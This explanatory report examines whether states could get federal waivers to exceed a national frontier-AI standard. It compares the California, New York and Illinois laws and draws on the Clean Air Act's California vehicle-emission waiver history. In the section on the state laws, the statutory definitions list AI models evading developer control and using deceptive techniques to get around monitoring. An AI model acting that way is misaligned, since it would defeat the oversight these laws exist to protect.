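# Waivers that would let a state exceed a federal AI standard

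## Preemption, waivers and the state AI laws at stake

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models. When Congress writes a national rule, it also has to decide whether states may set stricter ones. Allowing them could leave companies facing a different rule in each state, while forbidding them would limit everyone to the protection the national rule gives. A waiver is a compromise in which federal law generally displaces state rules, but a state can apply to a federal agency for permission to enforce a stricter one. The best-known example is in the Clean Air Act, which lets California set its own vehicle-emission standards if the Environmental Protection Agency agrees.

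California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating developers of the most advanced AI models, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would override such laws.

### Floors, ceilings and waivers

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, and courts can also infer preemption. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) describes one inferred form, field preemption, in which federal regulation is so pervasive that courts find it leaves no room for the states. Even then, the preempted field usually doesn't cover every aspect of a technology. Courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, but let many other state laws about those plants stand.

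Rubenstein points out in *Federalism & Algorithms* that the absence of a federal rule cannot preempt state law. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution does not let Congress simply bar states from legislating in a field. Congress must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in that field.

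A federal law could give AI developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents when a state legislature wants the reports within 72 hours. New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, while California chose 15 days. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA), a bipartisan House discussion draft of June 2026, also sets a 15-day deadline and would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

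If the federal duty is a floor, or national minimum, states may exceed it without federal approval. The state can pass its 72-hour law, and a developer that reports on the third day meets both deadlines. If the federal duty is a ceiling, states may not exceed it. The 72-hour law then has no force, even though a developer could easily comply with both the state and federal rules, and the state's attorney general cannot fine a company that files on day ten.

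Under a waiver scheme, the federal ceiling applies from the start, and a state must apply for permission to exceed it. The state submits its 72-hour rule to a federal agency and argues for it, and the agency judges the rule against criteria Congress set in the statute. For incident reports, these might be whether 72 hours protects the public at least as well as 15 days, and whether developers can meet the shorter deadline at a bearable cost. If the agency grants the waiver, the state can enforce its 72-hour rule while the 15-day rule still applies elsewhere. If the agency refuses, the 15-day rule applies everywhere. Some statutes call a waiver an exemption.

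A state can have a 72-hour reporting rule under either a federal floor or a granted waiver, but the waiver gives it less control. If its application sits in the agency for two years, the 15-day rule applies for those two years, while under a floor the state wouldn't have to wait for federal approval. The state also has to justify its rule under the federal criteria. Under a floor, the legislature could choose 72 hours simply because it thinks 15 days is too slow. A waiver may also be easier to undo, since an agency might withdraw it by its own decision, if the law lets it, whereas Congress would need a new statute to turn a floor into a ceiling. For the industry, a waiver system limits the number of departures from the national rule and provides one place to argue against each of them.

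### What the three state laws require

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then repealed it and replaced it with a text much closer to California's, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in two stages, with most provisions starting on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

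The three statutes share most of their definitions, often word for word. A frontier model is a broadly capable model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The first version of New York's law defined large developers by computing power, and the 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

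All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

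The central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. California's statute, reproduced in the legal database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to cover ten topics in its framework. The topics include the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and the risks of using the model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons. The New York and Illinois laws have the same ten topics. None of the three legislatures set the thresholds or the safeguards. Each developer sets its own, and the state can penalise it for not following them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee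 noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers include summaries of their risk assessments in that report, and about every three months they send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Incident reporting is where the laws part ways. They agree on what counts as a critical safety incident:

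- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

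California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company may reasonably believe an incident has happened well before it would say it had discovered one, so the gap between the two states' deadlines could exceed twelve days. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, count the 72-hour deadline among the act's marked departures from California's law. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting at reasonable belief. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

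Only Illinois requires audits. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but not to hire any. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to retain an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can insist on conditions, such as having them read on its premises. The audit covers compliance with the act's framework and transparency duties, so it tests whether the developer follows its own framework, not whether the model is safe. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary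 within 30 days of receiving it. The framework duty also starts on January 1, 2028, a year after the duty to report incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, for most duties |
| Published safety framework | From the start | From the start | From January 1, 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
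| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Ownership and contact filing | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The ownership and contact filing is the closest thing in these laws to a license. From the start of 2027, a large frontier developer may build, release or run its models in New York or Illinois only if it has a current statement on file there and pays its share of the regulator's costs. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but in all three states the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

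Each law already has a provision for a future federal rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and a developer can satisfy the state's reporting duty by following the federal one. New York has a similar clause but requires copies of the reports. In Illinois, complying with the federal rule can satisfy the whole act if that rule also requires equivalent independent audits. These clauses are the reverse of a waiver, since state officials judge whether the federal rule is good enough. California could accept a federal 15-day duty at once. It is hard to see how New York or Illinois could call 15 days substantially equivalent to 72 hours, so developers there would have two deadlines unless Congress preempted the shorter one.

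### One national rule or several

The economic argument for uniformity starts with how companies make and sell foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which AI products run. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe these models as fairly homogeneous goods with high up-front costs and low costs for each additional customer. A company trains a model once and sells it across the country, so one state's rule about training or testing also affects customers in the other forty-nine. That state's legislators can hardly measure the costs to those customers and have little reason to consider them.

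The federal government also has more expertise than the states. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and no state could keep a comparable staff for its own market. The federal government has most of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Bullock, who opposes broad and early preemption, still thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development, because so much of it is interstate commerce.

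In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not materialized. Ten months later, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote of an "emerging patchwork". The statutes suggest that the differences are still mild. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit has met the strictest version of both duties, and is left mostly with duplicate paperwork for three sets of officials. The case for a federal ceiling rests more on what states might pass next. New York's earlier bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of deadly or costly incidents. The final act has no such ban, but another legislature could pass one, and a company could not then release a banned model nationwide even if other states allowed it.

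The usual argument on the other side is that states can experiment. Nobody yet knows whether a 72-hour deadline brings better warnings than a 15-day one or only hastier reports. Bullock objects that early preemption stops Congress, agencies and courts from learning such things, and he compares it to fixing the division of authority over electricity five or ten years after its invention. For frontier AI, though, the experiment is imperfect because the same few companies operate in every state. A company that has to report to New York within 72 hours will probably not wait 15 days to report to California. State laws may therefore make it easier to learn whether a duty is workable than which of two duties works better.

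State laws also protect against federal inaction, and the governors who signed these bills defended them on that ground. At the signing, Illinois's JB Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had "so far been unwilling", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", in a statement that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes. Rubenstein argues more broadly that Americans are far from agreeing on what AI policy should aim for, and that until they do, divided authority keeps any one institution from deciding alone.

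A waiver does more to let states test stricter rules than to protect them against federal inaction. One state with a 72-hour rule is enough to find out whether developers can meet it. But the state needs federal permission, and an administration that does little to enforce its own 15-day duty may be slow to approve a stricter one. How much protection remains depends on how far the statute limits the agency's discretion to refuse a waiver and how hard it makes withdrawing one later.

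## The Clean Air Act waiver for California and how EPA decides it

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must grant California a waiver unless it finds a particular fault in the state's request, and whoever opposes the waiver has to prove that fault. In 1967 the House of Representatives voted down a proposal to make California prove its case instead.

### The 1967 compromise

One morning in July 1943, a fog burned the eyes and noses of people in Los Angeles, who at first took it for a Japanese chemical attack. *Commandeering, Preemption, and Vehicle Emissions Regulation Post-Murphy v. NCAA* (Raether, 2020) says scientists needed most of a decade to trace the smog to cars. In 1950, Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, published the first study linking the two.

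In 1959 California's legislature gave the state's public health director until February 1960 to work out how much exhaust pollution was compatible with public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). In 1964 the state adopted emission standards for 1966 model-year cars, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has produced most of the case law on California's waivers.

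In 1965, Congress let the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare set national emission standards. The law had no preemption clause, so several other states began drawing up their own programs. Carmakers foresaw fifty-one sets of requirements, one from each state and one from the federal government. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), the leading case on the waiver, that this never happened. Congress preempted the states before the first federal standards took effect with the 1968 model year. It acted on a prediction that rules would differ from state to state, much as supporters of AI preemption ask it to do now.

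The auto industry told the Senate that it needed a single national standard because of the way it manufactured cars. California wanted to keep its right to set stricter limits for its own conditions. The Senate committee's bill barred all states from regulating emissions from new cars but required the Secretary to waive the ban for California. Senator George Murphy of California had persuaded the committee to make the exception. He argued that the state would serve as a "testing agent" for pollution controls and that the whole country would benefit from what it learned. Federal officials had already borrowed much of their first set of standards from California, which gave his argument some support.

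Carmakers did better in the House committee, which changed the Senate's wording so that the Secretary "may" waive preemption "upon a showing by California" that its standards were stricter than the federal ones. Stanford's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues 50-year struggle* describes the committee as eliminating the waiver, but the text that the D.C. Circuit quotes kept one, though California would have had to make that showing to get it. John Moss, a California congressman who had dissented in the committee, then offered an amendment on the House floor to restore the Senate's words. Members debated whether California should have to justify each of its rules to a federal officer, and the House adopted the amendment. Carmakers, who had asked for one standard and feared fifty-one, ended up with two.

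### Section 209, clause by clause

Under subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *State standards*, the current text of section 209, no state or local government may "adopt or attempt to enforce" any standard relating to emissions from new motor vehicles or their engines. A state also may not require an emissions inspection or certificate before a new vehicle's first sale or registration. Subsection (d) preserves states' power over vehicles that are already registered, including the power to restrict where or how people drive them.

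Under the waiver provision, subsection (b), EPA "shall" waive the ban, after public notice and an opportunity for a hearing, for any state that had adopted emission standards for new vehicles before March 30, 1966. Standards for crankcase emissions, the fumes that leak from inside the engine block, don't count. Congress named no state, but only California met the condition, and no other state can qualify now that the date has passed.

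California must first determine that, "in the aggregate", its standards protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. The state makes this finding, and EPA reviews it. EPA must then refuse the waiver if it finds any one of three things:

- (A) California's determination is "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a rational basis;
- (B) California "does not need such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions";
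- (C) the standards and the procedures for enforcing them are not consistent with section 202(a), under which EPA sets its own vehicle standards.

Courts have read ground (C) narrowly, so California's rules don't have to resemble the federal ones. Section 202(a) requires EPA to give manufacturers enough time to develop the technology for a new standard, with appropriate consideration of the cost. California's rules are consistent with section 202(a) if manufacturers can meet them in the time allowed and if a car can pass both the state's and EPA's certification tests.

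In a case before the D.C. Circuit (1998), businesses that make replacement car parts tried to widen ground (C). California required new cars to carry diagnostic computers that detect faults in the emission controls and are hard to reprogram. The businesses argued that EPA should have refused the waiver because this requirement violated another part of section 202, which guarantees mechanics access to diagnostic information. The court ruled that section 209(b) contains the only tests California has to pass. The court reasoned that if the state had to satisfy every subsection that mentions section 202(a), it would lose most of the freedom the waiver was meant to give it. It also found that the tamper-proofing did not keep mechanics from the information they needed for repairs.

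In 1990 Congress added subsection (e), which covers engines that aren't used on roads. California can apply for an "authorization" to regulate most of them, under nearly the same three tests. But no state, including California, may set standards for new locomotives or for new construction and farm engines under 175 horsepower. Congress can therefore offer a waiver for most of a field and still bar every state from regulating particular products.

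### The 1977 changes

The 1967 waiver covered only standards "more stringent than applicable Federal standards", so each California limit had to be at least as strict as its federal counterpart. By the 1970s this had become a problem for the state, which worried more about nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog, than about carbon monoxide. Engineers might not be able to build a car that met both California's preferred nitrogen oxide limit and the federal carbon monoxide limit.

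In 1977 Congress let California judge its standards "in the aggregate". The state could then accept a weaker limit on one pollutant in exchange for a stricter limit on another, as long as it reasonably judged the whole package at least as protective as the federal standards. If every California standard is at least as strict as its federal equivalent, the law automatically treats the package as meeting this test. The House committee wrote that it wanted to give California "the broadest possible discretion" in choosing how to protect its citizens.

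Before 1977, a car built for California automatically met the federal standards, and some manufacturers sold such cars nationwide. Once California could relax its carbon monoxide limit, a California car might fail the federal test. Congress therefore added a clause under which a car subject to California's standards counts as meeting the federal standards if it meets California's.

Ford argued that the clause should let it sell California cars anywhere. It gave EPA data suggesting that these cars would cost less and use less gasoline than cars built to the federal standards. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Ford in August 1979, with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority reasoned that California's standards apply only to cars for sale in California, and that Congress had let the state "blaze its own trail with a minimum of federal oversight". It thought it would be odd for rules that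 California wrote for its own problems, and that federal officials had barely examined, to become an alternative to the national standards everywhere else.

If a waiver covers only strictly tougher rules, a company can satisfy both governments with one product built to the tougher standard. It may need two products under an aggregate test. A state that could offset a weaker AI reporting duty with a stronger audit duty might likewise leave developers with two sets of procedures.

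### How other states copy California

The 1977 amendments also let other states adopt California's vehicle standards. Until then, those states had few ways to cut pollution from new cars, even where federal law required them to bring their air up to national standards. Section 177 of the act, titled *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* in the U.S. Code, now requires a state that adopts California's standards to have a federally approved plan for areas that don't meet the national ones.

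A state that adopts California's standards must copy them exactly, and EPA must have granted California a waiver for them. Both states must adopt the standards at least two years before the first model year they cover, so that manufacturers have time to prepare. The copying state doesn't need its own waiver from EPA.

In 1990 Congress tightened the rule for states that copy California's standards. They may not restrict the sale of a car that California has certified, or do anything that would force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle" different from both the federal and the California car. Otherwise, a state could have copied California's emission limits exactly and then added a testing or sales requirement that only a redesigned car could meet.

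The Congressional Research Service reports that by 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California estimates that it and these states accounted for about 40 percent of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles in 2023, and about a quarter of new heavy vehicles. The copying rule has kept the number of standards at two while letting California's spread over a large part of the market. It also makes each EPA decision more important, because if EPA refuses California a waiver, no other state can adopt the standard either.

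A California rule can affect cars sold in other states if the federal government accepts compliance with it as an alternative to its own rule. EPA did this for the diagnostic computers. A separate federal rule let manufacturers meet the national requirement by meeting California's, apart from the tamper-proofing. By November 1997, only one major manufacturer was still certifying cars specifically to EPA's version, according to an EPA letter that the D.C. Circuit quoted. The others could build one kind of car for the whole country. Ford had asked the court for much the same result in 1979, but EPA had made no such rule in that case.

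### Who has to prove what

Most of the law on how far EPA may second-guess California comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision in the Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association case. The case began when the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, found that cars on the road polluted more than the prototypes that had passed its tests. CARB's staff thought poor maintenance was one reason. Manufacturers could require owners to do a long list of maintenance, and no longer had to honor the emissions warranty if an owner neglected it.

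In May 1977 CARB limited how much maintenance manufacturers could require. For example, they could ask owners to service the spark plugs no more often than every 30,000 miles, which encouraged manufacturers to use more durable parts. EPA granted a waiver for the rules in July 1978. Chrysler, General Motors and several trade associations asked the court to overturn the waiver.

The companies argued that California had to show that it met the tests for a waiver, and that EPA had to confirm this before granting one. The court disagreed, relying first on the word "shall". Once California has made its determination and EPA has held a hearing, EPA has to grant the waiver unless it finds one of the three grounds for refusal. It doesn't have to find that all three are absent. In the vote on the Moss amendment, the House had also rejected wording that would have put the burden on California. Finally,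 the burden of proof usually falls on the side with the relevant information, and manufacturers know best what they can build.

If Congress used the same design for AI, and New York sought a waiver for its 72-hour reporting deadline, the burden of proof would be on developers to show that they couldn't meet it. Their own incident records would be the natural evidence, and developers would have a reason to produce them.

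Opponents of a waiver need "clear and compelling evidence" to show that a California rule undermines the protection the state's standards give, but only a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not) to show that manufacturers can't comply in time. The court linked the lower standard to Congress's wish to avoid disrupting the industry. It didn't decide how strong the evidence must be under ground (B), California's need for its standards, because it held that ground (B) didn't apply to the maintenance rules.

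General Motors had written to EPA of its "belief" that the rules might weaken California's protections, but it gave no data. The court treated the letter as argument rather than evidence. Manufacturers did have test data showing that drive belts lost tension after a car's first use, which suggested that the maintenance intervals might be too long. But the belts lost most of it in the first twenty miles and then stabilized, so EPA concluded that a dealer could check them before selling the car. The court accepted EPA's conclusion.

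EPA had also declined to consider whether California needed the maintenance rules to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". It distinguished between standards, which are numerical limits such as 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and procedures for enforcing them. The court agreed that the need test applies only to the standards. No state could show that its air quality required a particular spark plug schedule, and if EPA could refuse a waiver on that basis, "it is unlikely that a contested waiver request would ever be granted". For enforcement procedures attached to standards that already have a waiver, EPA considers only whether the procedures weaken those standards and whether manufacturers can comply. Reporting duties and audits resemble the maintenance rules more than an emission limit, so an AI statute that borrowed this wording would leave unclear what counts as the standard.

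The companies also raised objections outside the three grounds, saying the maintenance rules violated their right to communicate with customers and reduced competition in car repair. The court held that EPA didn't have to consider either objection when deciding on the waiver. The agency has no general power to judge whether a California rule is in the public interest. Even the cost of compliance matters mainly as a reason to give manufacturers more time to prepare. The companies could still bring their constitutional claims to court, where the judges rejected them, and could challenge California's rules in the state's own courts.

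The same court upheld another California waiver, for an optional 100,000-mile nitrogen oxides test, in a companion case that year, according to ELR's *Motor & Equip. Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA (II)* (1979). The manufacturers had again failed to show that EPA ignored evidence that the test was infeasible.

Anyone who sues over a granted waiver faces two layers of deference. EPA asks whether California's judgment about its own standards was arbitrary, and the court then asks whether EPA's judgment was arbitrary. Neither decides whether the California rule is a good one. EPA still has what the court called "the burden of acting reasonably". It must weigh opponents' evidence, and a court can set aside a waiver if the agency ignores that evidence or answers it with unsupported assertions.

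In all of these cases, EPA had granted the waiver. If a state sued over a refusal, the court would also be reluctant to replace the agency's judgment with its own, although EPA would have to point to evidence for at least one of the three grounds for refusal. The case law is therefore more useful for defending a waiver that EPA has granted than for helping California challenge a refusal.

The 1979 ruling also rested partly on respect for EPA's reading of the statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency simply because its reading of an unclear statute is reasonable. EPA argued later that year that its approach to waivers still deserved respect because the agency had adopted it early and kept to it. EPA may not need that argument on the burden of proof, since the 1979 court relied mainly on the words of section 209 and the history of the House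 vote.

### One application, from request to grant

Advanced Clean Cars II is California's rules for new cars and light and medium trucks from the 2026 model year. The rules tighten limits on smog-forming pollutants and require manufacturers to sell more zero-emission vehicles, with the requirements rising until 2035. The state completed its approval of the rules on November 30, 2022. Almost six months later, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) asked EPA for a waiver, submitting a cover letter, a supporting memo and the state rulemaking records. EPA's *California State Motor Vehicle and Engine Pollution Control Standards* (2024) describes the later steps and announces and explains the decision.

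| Date | Step | Time since the request |
|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2023 | CARB requests the waiver | |
| December 26, 2023 | EPA publishes a notice and invites comments | 218 days |
| January 10, 2024 | EPA holds a public hearing | 233 days |
| February 27, 2024 | Written comments close | 281 days |
| December 2024 | EPA grants the waiver | About 19 months |

EPA took seven months to publish the notice. The public then had about two months to comment, and when someone asked for another month, EPA refused the next day. After the comment period closed, the agency took more than nine months to decide. The Congressional Research Service dates the grant to January 2025, apparently using the date it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

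Comments came from state and local governments, health and environmental groups, industry and others. EPA considered the three grounds for refusal and concluded that opponents hadn't proved any of them. It separately addressed broader legal objections, including that Congress may not give California a power it denies to other states and that federal fuel-economy law displaces the California rules. None of these led EPA to refuse the waiver, but Congress voted to cancel it in 2025.

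California can't enforce a rule until EPA answers its waiver request, and Congress set no deadline in section 209 for that answer. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council advised EPA to speed up requests it considered uncontroversial and to set a time limit for the rest, according to Environmental Protection's *Government Study Finds California's Emissions Standards Scientifically Sound* (2006). The committee suggested a limit of two years because California's rules couldn't take effect sooner than that.

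By that measure, EPA decided on Advanced Clean Cars II on time. But two years is a long time for a manufacturer to design cars without knowing whether the rule will apply. The same wait would be a bigger problem for an AI rule, because developers can release several new models in two years, and the rule could be out of date before the state had permission to enforce it.

### How often EPA has refused

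California has made more than 100 waiver requests since 1967, and EPA has refused one, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2008 EPA refused a waiver for the state's first greenhouse-gas standards for cars, but it reversed that decision the following year. EPA has also withdrawn one waiver that it had already granted. It did so in 2019, and that waiver also covered greenhouse-gas standards.

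The count makes the process look a little easier than it is. It includes authorizations for nonroad engines and decisions that an amended California rule falls within an existing waiver. Whether an amendment falls within a waiver is often a smaller question than whether to allow a new program. Raether notes that EPA has sometimes delayed its decisions or refused part of a request.

A request that California withdraws doesn't count as a refusal either. Around the turn of 2025, EPA approved only parts of the state's rules for harbor craft and for refrigeration units on trucks and trailers, and took no action on the rest. California then withdrew the remaining parts of those requests, along with its entire requests for its truck fleet and locomotive programs. Neither of those two programs had a waiver or an authorization, but the number of refusals stayed at one.

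## California's greenhouse-gas waiver from 2005 to 2025

Between 2008 and 2022, EPA made five decisions about California's limits on greenhouse gases from cars, including its only refusal and its only withdrawal of a waiver. It reversed its position each time the presidency changed parties, although the wording of section 209(b) stayed the same. Most of the dispute was over ground (B), under which EPA must refuse a waiver if California "does not need such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".

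| Decision | President | Outcome | What California had to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | George W. Bush | Refusal | The greenhouse-gas standards themselves |
| July 2009 | Obama | Grant | A vehicle program of its own |
| January 2013 | Obama | Grant for Advanced Clean Cars | A vehicle program of its own |
| September 2019 | Trump | Withdrawal of part of the 2013 waiver | The greenhouse-gas and electric-car standards themselves |
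| March 2022 | Biden | Restoration of that part | A vehicle program of its own |

### The 2005 request and the 2008 refusal

CARB approved the first limits in September 2004. Each large manufacturer had to keep the average greenhouse-gas emissions of the new cars it sold in California below a limit that fell in steps from the 2009 to the 2016 model year. A manufacturer that missed the limit had five years to make up the difference with credits it earned later or bought from a competitor.

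CARB asked for a waiver on December 21, 2005. EPA began its formal review only after the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in April 2007, that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. That December, EPA (2007) announced its refusal in a letter from its administrator, Stephen Johnson, to Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger. Johnson cited "the global nature of the problem of climate change" and said he had told his staff to draft the detailed reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *California's Waiver Request Under the Clean Air Act to Control Greenhouse Gases* cites press reports that he had gone against the unanimous advice of EPA's technical and legal staff. GAO, Congress's audit office, pointed out that EPA had never before refused a request outright or used ground (B) as its reason.

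EPA published its detailed reasons in March 2008 in *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards* (2008). Johnson first had to address a 1984 EPA decision on California's limits for particulates, or soot. Opponents of those limits had argued that California must show it needed them because of its soot problem. EPA instead asked whether California still needed its own vehicle program. It considered the conditions that turn exhaust into smog and soot there, such as the large number of cars and the warm layers of air that trap pollution near the ground. Those conditions persisted, so EPA's later reviews under ground (B) were usually brief.

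Johnson kept this approach for smog and soot but rejected it for greenhouse gases. These gases stay in the atmosphere for decades or centuries and mix around the globe rather than being trapped by California's geography, so their concentration over the state is practically the same as anywhere else. A ton of carbon dioxide from a car in Los Angeles adds no more to that concentration than a ton from any other place. Johnson concluded that Congress had written the waiver for pollution that has local causes and that a state could reduce through local rules. He relied on the congressional debates of 1967, in which members discussed California's smog, climate and topography.

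Johnson gave a second reason, in case the effects of climate change mattered as well as its causes. The 1967 Senate report had referred to circumstances in California "sufficiently different from the nation as a whole" to justify separate standards. Johnson's own notice contained a good deal of evidence that California was unusually exposed. The state had the country's largest farm economy, which depended on irrigation, and a quarter of the people living on the nation's ocean coasts. Warming would shrink the mountain snowpack that supplied water in spring and summer, and worsen smog.

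Johnson answered that rising seas would do as much damage or more on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, and that temperatures in some other places had risen as much as in California. Officials from more than a dozen other states and localities had supported California's request, and many described the floods, heat and storms they expected at home. EPA thought their comments might show that California's conditions weren't extraordinary.

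### The 2009 grant

Schwarzenegger asked President Obama to reconsider the refusal on January 21, 2009, the day after Obama took office. EPA held another hearing and received nearly 500,000 written comments over the whole process, most of them in favor of the waiver. The new administrator, Lisa Jackson, granted the waiver on June 30. EPA's *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards* (2009) withdrew the 2008 refusal and rejected its interpretation of ground (B).

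Jackson returned to the question EPA had asked in 1984, which was whether California still needed its own vehicle program. Nobody had argued that it didn't, so the waiver's opponents hadn't met their burden of proof. She also applied both of Johnson's tests and concluded in EPA (2009) that the waiver passed them.

Jackson pointed out that hotter weather raises levels of ozone, the main ingredient of smog. One review in the record estimated that climate change would add 1 to 10 parts per billion of summer ozone in polluted regions over the coming decades. Johnson had dismissed this link because the gases behind the warming came from all over the world. Jackson thought it was enough that California had a logical reason to treat greenhouse-gas cuts as part of its effort against smog.

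On the effects, opponents had shown that other states faced some of the same harms, but Jackson replied that they hadn't shown any other state or region faced as wide a range. Johnson had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. Jackson resolved the doubt in California's favor, which fits the burden of proof that the D.C. Circuit set out in 1979.

Carmakers said they might have relied on the 2008 refusal when planning their 2009 models. Jackson thought the waiver could lawfully cover that model year, but she barred California from penalizing companies for shortfalls in it.

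The grant split the national market less than the dispute might suggest. In May 2009, Obama had announced national standards for greenhouse gases and fuel economy for the 2012 to 2016 model years. California promised to treat cars that met those standards as meeting its own, according to EPA (2009). The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Automobile Dealers Association sued over the waiver anyway. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in April 2011 for lack of jurisdiction, EPA later reported, so the court never decided which administrator had read the statute correctly.

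### What "such State standards" means

Under ground (B), EPA considers whether California needs "such State standards". Jackson took this phrase to mean all the standards in California's program for a class of vehicles. It comes just after the sentence in which California judges its standards "in the aggregate", so it most naturally refers to the same group. The 1977 amendments support her reading, since California could hardly show that it needed its weaker carbon monoxide limit if EPA looked at that limit alone. In 1984 EPA had also argued that manufacturers mainly objected to having to meet a second program at all, and that once they had to, another standard would add little to the administrative burden.

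Johnson thought the words could also refer only to the standards in the request before him. "In the aggregate" doesn't appear in ground (B), and the plural "standards" proves little because most requests cover several. EPA could deal with the carbon monoxide limit by treating it as part of California's plan against smog. A new standard can also force manufacturers to redesign their cars, even if they must already follow a separate California program. Finally, Johnson wanted ground (B) to have some effect. If California only has to need some program, smog in Los Angeles can justify a limit on any pollutant from cars, even one unrelated to smog.

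Jackson replied that EPA could still refuse a waiver if California's air became clean enough for the state to no longer need its own program. That could take a long time. Around the end of 2012, EPA projected that only seven of the country's roughly 3,000 counties might need state or local action to meet a new limit on fine particles by 2020. All seven were in California, according to EPA's *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards* (2013). On Jackson's reading, ground (B) therefore barely restricts California for now, and opponents have to rely on the other two grounds. Congress may well have wanted that. The House committee had wide discretion in mind in 1977, which fits an occasional check on whether the state still needs its special status better than a fresh inquiry into every rule.

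Johnson's reading was also inconsistent. He judged California's program as a whole when a rule dealt with smog but judged standards individually when they dealt with greenhouse gases, although the statute uses the same words for both. The members of Congress who debated the waiver in 1967 talked about smog because that was the problem they faced, so their silence about global pollution is weak evidence that they meant to exclude it. EPA could avoid the inconsistency by judging every standard separately, but it would then have to reconsider whether California needs its smog and soot rules too, which Johnson said he didn't want to do.

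Even if EPA judges greenhouse-gas standards separately, it has to decide what counts as a "condition". If only local causes count, California can never get a waiver for a global pollutant, however much damage the pollutant does there. If effects count, California might qualify, but EPA must also decide how unusual the effects have to be. The word "extraordinary" suggests a comparison with other places. Yet EPA had said in 1984 that California's pollution didn't have to be the worst in the country, and it had never refused a waiver on the grounds that other states also had smog.

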